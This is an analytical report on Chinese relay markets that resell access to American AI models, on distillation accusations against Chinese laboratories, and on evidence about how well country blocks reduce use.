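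Relays also have legitimate uses. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, points out that companies run similar servers to store repeated answers and reduce their AI bills. American aggregators such as OpenRouter give developers access to hundreds of models through one account, under agreements with the model companies. A provider that notices a relay therefore has to find out what it is for.

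### Counting relays

The security company Team Cymru made the largest published count of relays in 2026. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 host networks. The largest network had about 11% of them, so removing every relay there would have left about 9,700.

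The rise to 80,000 may be due more to longer scanning than to new relays. More than 99% of the first group ran one of two freely available programs, so the researchers probably recognised relays by their software. If so, the count would leave out relays that run other software, and it could include relays that companies run on the same programs for their own staff.

The evidence of Chinese use comes from a much smaller group of relays, which Team Cymru studied at a few American hosting companies. Over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. In eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. The address count doesn't show how many people used the relays, since a whole office may share one address and a reseller with hundreds of customers may use only one. The 304 relays are less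 than 3% of the first count, so the headline claim that 80,000 relays are helping users in China goes well beyond what the traffic data show.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't see the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was copying the model.

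Ordinary programming could produce the same ratio. A coding assistant usually resends the conversation with every request, including the files it has read. If a request carries 200 kilobytes of code and the answer is 3.5 kilobytes, the ratio of input to output is about 57 to 1. A laboratory collecting long answers as training data would tend to have a lower ratio, but a laboratory using Claude to grade its own model's work might not.

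### Who supplies the relays

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a study by Qian published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, gives the fullest description of the market. Relay operators buy from specialists, including merchants who collect accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers and dealers in payment cards. Their customers include students, professors, programmers, companies and smaller resellers.

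Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if a provider closes one operator's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours. Team Cymru's findings fit her description. Of the 26 commercial sponsors of the most common relay program, 15 sell access to models through relays, seven sell residential proxies and two sell accounts.

Starting a relay is also cheap. An operator told the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that it takes 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, roughly $300 to $700 (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). The trade is not well hidden, either. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models.

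Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it is hard to say how common it is. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registered people by scanning their irises, is a documented precedent. Dealers collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each. If a buyer misuses an account, the person whose face is on file may have to explain it.

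### Why access is so cheap

Relays often charge far less than the provider. Qian found that one yuan, about 14 US cents, typically bought Claude use worth a dollar at official prices. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 relays in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of use for 425 yuan, or about $60.

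An operator can offer a large discount without stealing anything, because subscriptions have a flat price and most subscribers use much less than their limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200 monthly subscription allows $2,000 of use at API prices. Ten people who share it can cover the cost by paying $20 each, and if they use the full allowance, they pay a tenth of the API price. One operator told China Newsweek that a single account had served dozens of people in one day.

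Other accounts come from free sign-up credit and from discounts meant for students or companies. Some come from stolen cards and keys, which cost the relay little or nothing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims of such theft received bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cryptocurrency helps move the money, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026).

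The same operator thought that a relay whose costs were under a tenth of the official price was probably getting its access illicitly. He had an interest in saying so, because he shared subscriptions and considered that legal. But by his rule, the ten cheapest relays on Lenhard's list would all be suspect, since each sold at a discount of more than 94%.

Relays that customers trust seem to charge more. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post by a Chinese user, lists answers from Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) at the most reputable relays. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, cost $4.20. The author argues that Chinese developers struggle to compete with American models at such prices, even though the American companies don't sell in China.

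### What the buyers get

Customers can't easily tell which model is answering them. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 relays and found that many supplied a different model from the one they advertised. According to Qian, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82% on a medical test, while the model a relay sold under that name scored 37.00%.

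If a customer in Shanghai pays a relay for Claude but the relay swaps in a cheap Chinese model, the customer has lost money without reaching Claude, so the sale is not a failure of Anthropic's enforcement. The number of people who buy from relays will therefore overstate the number who reach a frontier model, but seventeen relays are too few to estimate by how much.

Some relays also attack their customers. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and her research group tested more than 400 relays. China Newsweek reported that nine inserted malicious code into their replies and one broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. The nine were only about 2% of the relays tested, but a coding assistant may run the code it receives on the customer's own computer.

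A relay's operator can also read and keep every prompt and answer that passes through it. When a customer is programming, these logs contain their company's code, the model's attempts and the corrections that worked, all of which are useful for training another model.

Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit by selling logs and offer cheap access to attract customers. A Shanghai lawyer and China's Ministry of State Security have also said that relays sell user data to model companies. None of them has published records of a sale, and Qian calls the practice unverified. She found collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on a public site for sharing models and data.

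If laboratories do buy logs, a provider would have great difficulty noticing, because the laboratory wouldn't need an account or send any requests. The provider would see only routine questions from ordinary programmers.

### Distillation through networks of accounts

AI companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts such uses but warns that a rival could use distillation to copy a model's abilities without its safety measures.

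In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
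| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data and servers, with timing that fitted its product plans |

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 700 each, which a busy programmer with a coding assistant could reach in a few days. Even if Anthropic had capped every account at 30 exchanges a day, the accounts could have reached the same total in about 22 days.

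DeepSeek's total was small compared with the others, but distillation doesn't need an enormous number of examples. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 to train smaller models on the output of its own R1 model. Among other things, it asked Claude for politically safe rewrites of questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to avoid censored topics.

Anthropic says that the companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A provider that found one suspicious request from such a network would therefore have learned little about whether the next request was also suspicious.

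Outsiders can't easily judge Anthropic's evidence because the company published its conclusions but not the underlying data. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the report to argue for export controls on chips. The report includes no response from those companies. However, other American companies made similar accusations. OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee that month accusing DeepSeek and others, according to Mahmood's written testimony in April. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long-running argument about the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

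The White House made the same accusation on 23 April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. Kratsios said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by the news site 4o4-ai.

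Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House misread the market. They describe proxies as something a few laboratories set up to extract American models. She found a large public trade that would exist without the laboratories, and Lawfare notes that students, developers and hobbyists help pay for it. If Qian and Lawfare are right, catching every laboratory would leave most relays in business, and the laboratories could come back as customers.

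### The joint advisory of 8 September

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, that distillation is the core of how they develop models, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly used the providers' APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and relays, and switched automatically when a provider blocked one route.

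The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. By then Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies for nine months and had been asking some customers for identity documents for two months. If the agencies are right, neither measure kept out Moonshot, one of the laboratories Anthropic most wanted to exclude.

Parts of the advisory are careless, though. It says that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, and those came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the dates and the list can't both be right as written. The list for Moonshot also includes an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so no country restriction could have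 kept Moonshot from using it.

The advisory also doesn't clearly distinguish distillation from ordinary use. It says MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, which breaks Anthropic's regional rule but doesn't involve training a model on Claude's answers.

### What a provider can still detect

Although a relay hides its customers' locations, the provider still has to process each prompt to answer it. The provider can therefore look for patterns of use that no single honest customer would produce.

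The amount of use is one clue that an account is being shared or resold. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing an account's use with its subscription type and watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, or individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. A subscription shared by dozens of people may also be busy at all hours, whereas one person's use usually stops while they sleep.

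Timing can also link accounts to each other. Anthropic took synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts as a sign that one operator was spreading work across them. MiniMax revealed itself when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The content of prompts may be more revealing. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write something like that, but Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

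Honest customers can also produce each of these clues. A programmer who leaves a coding assistant running overnight appears active at all hours. The Nairobi company with the homework app sends the same instructions with every pupil's question, perhaps thousands of times a day. But the company would normally use one account in its own name, so repetition across hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts is much stronger evidence than repetition alone.

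Anthropic hasn't published error rates for its detection software, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers it flags. Relays whose customers ask a moderate number of varied questions are probably the hardest to detect this way. These relays may also do the least harm, unless their operators sell the logs.

Lists of known relays can help too, and Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected providers. Such a list works only when a relay contacts the provider from the same address that customers connect to. Relays that use residential proxies contact the provider from different addresses. Seven of the sponsors sell proxies, which suggests that some relays do this.

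None of these methods shows which country a user is in. The provider may not need to know this to close a relay's accounts, because reselling accounts through these relays breaks its terms wherever the customers are.

Closing an account tells its operator that something gave them away. The three agencies suggest that providers could instead subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, making them less useful for training. This could work against a laboratory for a while, although the advisory says that some companies already test for it. It would be a bad way to treat customers whom the software flagged by mistake, because they could appeal a suspension but may use slightly worse answers without knowing there is a problem.

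### Why providers share what they find

Suppose an operator sends 30,000 similar prompts a day from 300 accounts, split equally among five AI providers and cloud platforms. Each company sees 6,000 prompts a day from 60 accounts. If each company investigates only groups of 100 accounts or more, none will investigate the operation, even though it uses 300 accounts in total.

Companies can find such an operation by sharing information. Anthropic says it attributed some of the campaigns with help from other companies that saw the same actors on their platforms. It says it now shares technical clues with AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the same for aggregators. Cloud platforms are especially important because a relay can buy Claude through them. According to 4o4-ai, the White House memo also promised American companies access to government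 intelligence, but Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If three providers act on the same list, an engineer whose company gateway is on it by error could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on the same day. IP addresses also change hands, so an entry that was correct in September may point to a different customer by December. Companies could reduce the damage if, after receiving a shared clue, they review the account before deciding whether to close it.

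### Arrests and warnings in China

Running a relay is risky in China too, for reasons that have little to do with American rules. In May 2026, a relay operator in Shanghai announced that he was closing his service. China Newsweek reported that police had detained him on criminal grounds. He said they detained him for illegally obtaining access to models and held him for 37 days, which is normally the longest that Chinese police can hold a suspect before prosecutors approve an arrest. He said he was out on bail and expected a conviction, and that he had handed over his proceeds and couldn't refund his customers' credit.

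On 8 June the Ministry of State Security publicly warned about relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It was worried about leaks of private data and illegal trade in it. The ministry also said that relays could be used to steal accounts and spy on developers' devices, and advised developers to use authorised platforms, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

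Shao Shiwei, the Shanghai lawyer, told China Newsweek that bypassing a foreign platform's technical protections can count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. In her view, an operator with 10,000 users and monthly sales of 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, could face three to seven years in prison. Sending customers' code and contracts to servers abroad may also break China's data laws.

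Qian had written in May that the Chinese government wasn't especially keen to stop its developers from using American models, and that running a relay became more dangerous as it grew. The Shanghai case is consistent with that, since the operator's account suggests the problem was how he got his access, not whom he sold it to. Such pressure would favour many small relays over a few large ones, and American providers would find the small ones harder to track.

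Some operators closed after the news from Shanghai, and wholesale suppliers began to ask resellers for a business licence. But the trade continued, and Team Cymru recorded thousands of Chinese IP addresses using relays in late August. One operator told China Newsweek he was building a new service that would charge more and offer only models whose makers had approved it. According to Shao, the service would have to exclude Claude and GPT, because nobody can lawfully resell them in mainland China.

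## What country blocks have done to actual use

To measure how much a country block reduces use of a model, a researcher needs to know how many people in the country still use the model and how many would use it without the block. The provider can't get either number from its logs, because anyone who gets past the block appears to be somewhere else.

Suppose 10,000 people in a country use a chat site, the provider blocks the country, and 6,000 of them continue through VPN servers in Germany. In the provider's logs, use from the blocked country falls by 100%, but it has actually fallen by 40%. If the site has ten million German users, the 6,000 VPN users raise that total by only 0.06%, so nobody would notice them.

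The provider could learn more on the day a block ends. If 6,000 accounts that had been connecting from Germany connected from the reopened country that day, most of their owners had probably been there all along. OpenAI could have counted such accounts when its block in Italy ended in April 2023, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure. Outside researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as searches for VPNs and the wording of scientific papers.

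### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns, and lifted it on 28 April. The announcement surprised nearly everyone, so researchers could compare Italians just before and just after it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 1,786 programmers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They subtracted the change in the Austrian and French users' activity from the change in the Italians', so that anything affecting all three countries, such as the approach of Easter, would cancel out. Their main measure was whether a user published a release on a given day, meaning a finished version of a program for others to install.

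Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days after the ban, roughly half the average of about 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had spent the first two days finding a way around the ban.

The estimate was very uncertain, though, with a margin of error from a tenth to nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

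A year later, the same economists replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban. More experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer issues (bug reports and requests attached to a project).

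This may be because the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners a lot of faulty code to fix, or because it distracted them. Either way, the 50% drop is not a reliable measure of how much the ban hurt Italy. Steady output also doesn't show that programmers kept using ChatGPT, since they could still use GitHub's own coding assistant.

The evidence on circumvention is the same in both versions. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to predict how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, actual searches were 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. The gap averaged 21 points over the week and shrank each day. The number of Italians reaching the Tor network through bridges, which are unlisted entry servers, was about 9% above the prediction, while the number using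 Tor's ordinary servers hardly changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this decline in searches as people quickly finding a VPN, but searches would also decline if people gave up or decided to wait. The researchers had no data on VPN use, so they couldn't calculate how many Italians did each.

Italy's block was also easy to get around because many users already had accounts opened legally with Italian phone numbers. By contrast, someone in Russia who wanted to open a new account that spring needed a foreign phone number as well as a foreign IP address.

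### British age checks and VPN downloads

People in Britain similarly rushed to get VPNs after 25 July 2025, when websites with pornography had to start checking that visitors in the United Kingdom were adults. VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's British download chart, and the VPN company Proton said its hourly sign-ups had increased by more than 1,400%.

A 1,400% increase means fifteen times the usual number, which could be 150 people an hour or 150,000. Download totals may count someone twice if they install an app on a phone and a tablet, and they include people who try it once and delete it. They leave out people who already had a VPN. The figures also don't show which sites people visited, or how many people gave up or proved their age.

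The British surge shows that many people will take one easy step to avoid a check they dislike. A foreign IP address was often enough, because the sites checked ages only for visitors who appeared to be in Britain. A barred Claude customer may also need a foreign phone number, a foreign card and perhaps somebody else's passport. Far fewer people will go to that much trouble, so VPN downloads would greatly overstate how many people in a restricted region get a working account.

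### ChatGPT in scientific papers

The best-known evidence that country blocks fail comes from a study of scientists' writing. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated how often researchers used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did and didn't offer it. More than 80% of the papers from countries without access came from China.

Bao and colleagues took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had ChatGPT polish them. They then trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions. Early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", and the software learned to recognise such habits. They applied it to preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. They counted a paper as coming from a country without access only if all its authors were in such countries.

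By August 2023, the software detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where OpenAI offered it. After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues found that use in biology and medicine was 7.9 percentage points higher in countries without access than in countries with it. In a second sample, mostly mathematics, physics and computing, the gap was 2.2 points.

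The gap that appeared after ChatGPT's release is far too large to be explained by the software mistaking Chinese scientists' English for ChatGPT's. Any detection in a paper from before ChatGPT existed is almost certainly false. In biology and medicine, the software flagged 2.4% of these older papers from countries without access and 2.0% of those from countries with it.

The study provides weaker evidence on whether the block reduced use at all. Its cleanest evidence comes from the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when scientists had no other major chatbot. In biology and medicine, Bao and colleagues found no difference between the two groups of countries in that period. But the software flagged only about 3% of papers then, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed, so real use was probably around 1% of papers. Even a perfect block would therefore have produced a difference of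 only about one percentage point, which is smaller than the study's margin of error of nearly two points either way.

By August 2023 use was much higher, but scientists' needs also differed more. A biologist in Wuhan who has to publish in English has more reason to polish an abstract with ChatGPT than a biologist in Leeds does. Bao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. The check is reasonable but rough, since scientists in China and Japan may face different pressure to publish.

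An abstract also reveals little about who used ChatGPT or what else they used it for. One laboratory member with a working account could polish everyone's papers, and so could an editing company in Singapore. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists in countries with access may have used ChatGPT more for other tasks, which the software couldn't detect. For example, the block could have sharply reduced programming with ChatGPT in China without affecting abstracts.

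The study is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's block didn't keep use in Chinese science close to zero, but it can't show how much the block reduced use.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between countries. Liang (2025) extended the measurement of AI-written text, with estimates of up to 22% for computing papers, but didn't test the effect of country blocks. A repeat would be harder in 2026 because Chinese scientists could be using chatbots from DeepSeek or Alibaba. In early 2023, any who used a chatbot were almost certainly using an American one.

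### OpenAI's 2024 cut-off

In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers that from 9 July it would do more to block API traffic from unsupported places. Bao and colleagues note that OpenAI had continued to detect such traffic from China. OpenAI had never offered its API in China, so it was tightening enforcement of an existing rule.

Within days of the warning, the Chinese AI companies Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering developers free use of their models and help with switching. Microsoft said that eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform, from data centres outside the country. Other developers could turn to relays.

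Nobody has published a count of how many developers chose each option. The free offers show that Chinese companies expected many to move, but a developer could accept the free credit and keep using OpenAI through a relay. Some companies may never have lost access to OpenAI's models because they had the Azure option.

Cloud platforms still provided access two years later. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* listed Azure among the ways Chinese companies had reached Claude. Such access breaks Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law, so the main risk to a company that gets caught is losing its account.

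### Hong Kong in 2026

Hong Kong is a better place than mainland China to study the effect of a provider's own block. On the mainland, the government's filters would force many people to use a VPN even if Anthropic served them. Hong Kong is outside those filters, so people there need a VPN for Claude mainly because Anthropic doesn't serve the city.

Some companies in Hong Kong stopped using Claude without Anthropic having to detect them. SQ Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that JPMorgan had removed Claude from the list of approved AI tools for its staff in the city, apparently after adopting a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Goldman Sachs had reportedly done the same in April. A large bank has lawyers who read supplier contracts, and it has little to gain from hiding an office's location.

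Individual users reported losing accounts in the autumn. Leiphone's *AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* described a wave of bans at the Chinese operations of Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft on 24 September. It said some Singapore accounts drew Anthropic's attention because of the previous Sunday, a working day in China to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday. Most offices in Singapore would have been closed, so normal weekday traffic from a Singapore account would have looked odd. If the report is right, Anthropic found these users through their work schedule, which a VPN doesn't hide.

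Complaints from Hong Kong followed about a week later. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), which drew partly on the South China Morning Post, reported that users there lost their accounts without warning. One had used Claude through a VPN for about six months before receiving an email from Anthropic that cited "suspicious signals". RB.ru, a Russian business site, reported that users in Russia had also lost access, including some with foreign IP addresses and payment methods.

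| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic doesn't serve Hong Kong, Macau, mainland China or Russia | Anthropic's published list |
| VPN users in Hong Kong and Russia lost accounts around the start of October | Users' own accounts, including a description of one email |
| Foreign payment methods didn't protect some of them | Press reports based on users |
| Anthropic introduced a new rule against VPNs | Nothing official; Jin found no announcement |

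The simplest explanation is that Anthropic began to enforce its existing rule more strictly. Users who had connected through a VPN for months may have thought Anthropic tolerated it, but the company may just not have noticed them. An outsider can't tell which is true until Anthropic closes the account.

Jin names only one prominent Russian, Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex. Anthropic doesn't serve people in Russia or Russian companies, and Jin doesn't report whether Maresov used a VPN, so his case is weak evidence about VPN users.

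A ban on someone in China may have nothing to do with location. *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude bans"; 袁, 2026) describes a Chinese user who had been careful for more than a year, at first writing only in English. Anthropic eventually closed the account because its system judged the user to be under 18. The user said that a ban for being Chinese would have been easier to accept.

### What Anthropic's own figures show

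According to 袁's account of Anthropic's prospectus, about 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion in revenue.

袁 thinks that Chinese users account for a large part of this money, but the prospectus figure covers every kind of violation. It would include payments from an American spammer and leave out those from a programmer in Shenzhen whom Anthropic never noticed. Revenue from restricted regions could therefore be well below the range or, in principle, above it. The figure shows that customers who break the rules often pay for a while before Anthropic catches them.

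Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but only 3.5% of bans were appealed, so Anthropic reversed less than 0.4% of all bans. That figure is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because wrongly banned customers often don't appeal, though many of the people who didn't appeal were probably spammers who had no case. Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by country or reason, so they can't be used to calculate how often location checks go wrong.

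Some of Anthropic's recent product changes seem inconsistent with blocking users in China. 袁 reports that Claude now has an interface in simplified and traditional Chinese, that its payment page offers UnionPay, China's main card network, and that customers can choose China as a billing region. One possible explanation is that Claude has many Chinese-speaking customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, and that some customers who legitimately live abroad still have Chinese cards.

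### Whether the trouble is worth causing

People who think country blocks fail can point to how many users get past them. WIRED's June 2026 report, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, found that Anthropic's safeguards had often failed. Within days of Fable 5's release that month, people in China had posted many impressions of it on social media. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that the company uses a range of changing detection methods and works to disrupt the networks that resell access.

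The same report also contains evidence that enforcement makes a difference. People in China can generally open and keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign card, but Claude users who take the same precautions still report sudden suspensions. WIRED links the growth of relays to these suspensions, because startups and other professional users want more dependable access, though relays carry risks too.

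The risk of suspension matters much more to a company that builds a product on one account than to a student who wants help with homework. Suppose a provider finds and closes 5% of barred accounts each month (an invented figure). The chance that an account lasts a full year is then 0.95¹² = 54%. A student who loses an account after eight months has still had eight months of help, but the company has a 46% chance of losing its account within the year, possibly while thousands of customers are using its product.

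Blocks therefore probably deter two groups most: companies that sell products built on a model, and companies like JPMorgan that follow contracts closely. They are much less effective against engineers at home, who can open another account. They also seem to do little to stop a well-funded laboratory, if the three US agencies are right that Moonshot took data from Fable 5. The extra trouble blocks cause may be worthwhile if a provider wants to keep its model out of Chinese commercial products, but making ordinary users' accounts unreliable does little to prevent distillation.

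Critics also worry that the blocks push customers toward Chinese models. RTÉ reported in 2025 that the absence of American chatbots had spurred the growth of Chinese ones. After the US government's nationality order in June 2026, Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting off foreigners advertised China's open models, which anyone can download and run. Investors seemed to agree. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% the following Monday, although the company had also just released a new model.

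Gordon also found that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, the American aggregator, were all Chinese in the week of the order. This is weak evidence that blocks push people towards Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers can buy American models there too, and price gave them a strong reason to choose Chinese ones anyway. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. OpenRouter's ranking also leaves out use by large companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

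People in China who give up Claude lose less than they would have in 2023, when they had no good substitute. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best in the world. Qian, who studied the relay market, told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind and that programmers could easily tell the difference. On either estimate, a Chinese company that obeys Anthropic's rule can still use a model about as good as the best American ones of late 2025 or early 2026, at a much lower price. A shop that needs a customer service chatbot may not think Claude is worth the risk of a ban, while a programmer who wants the best coding tool may still pay a relay for it.
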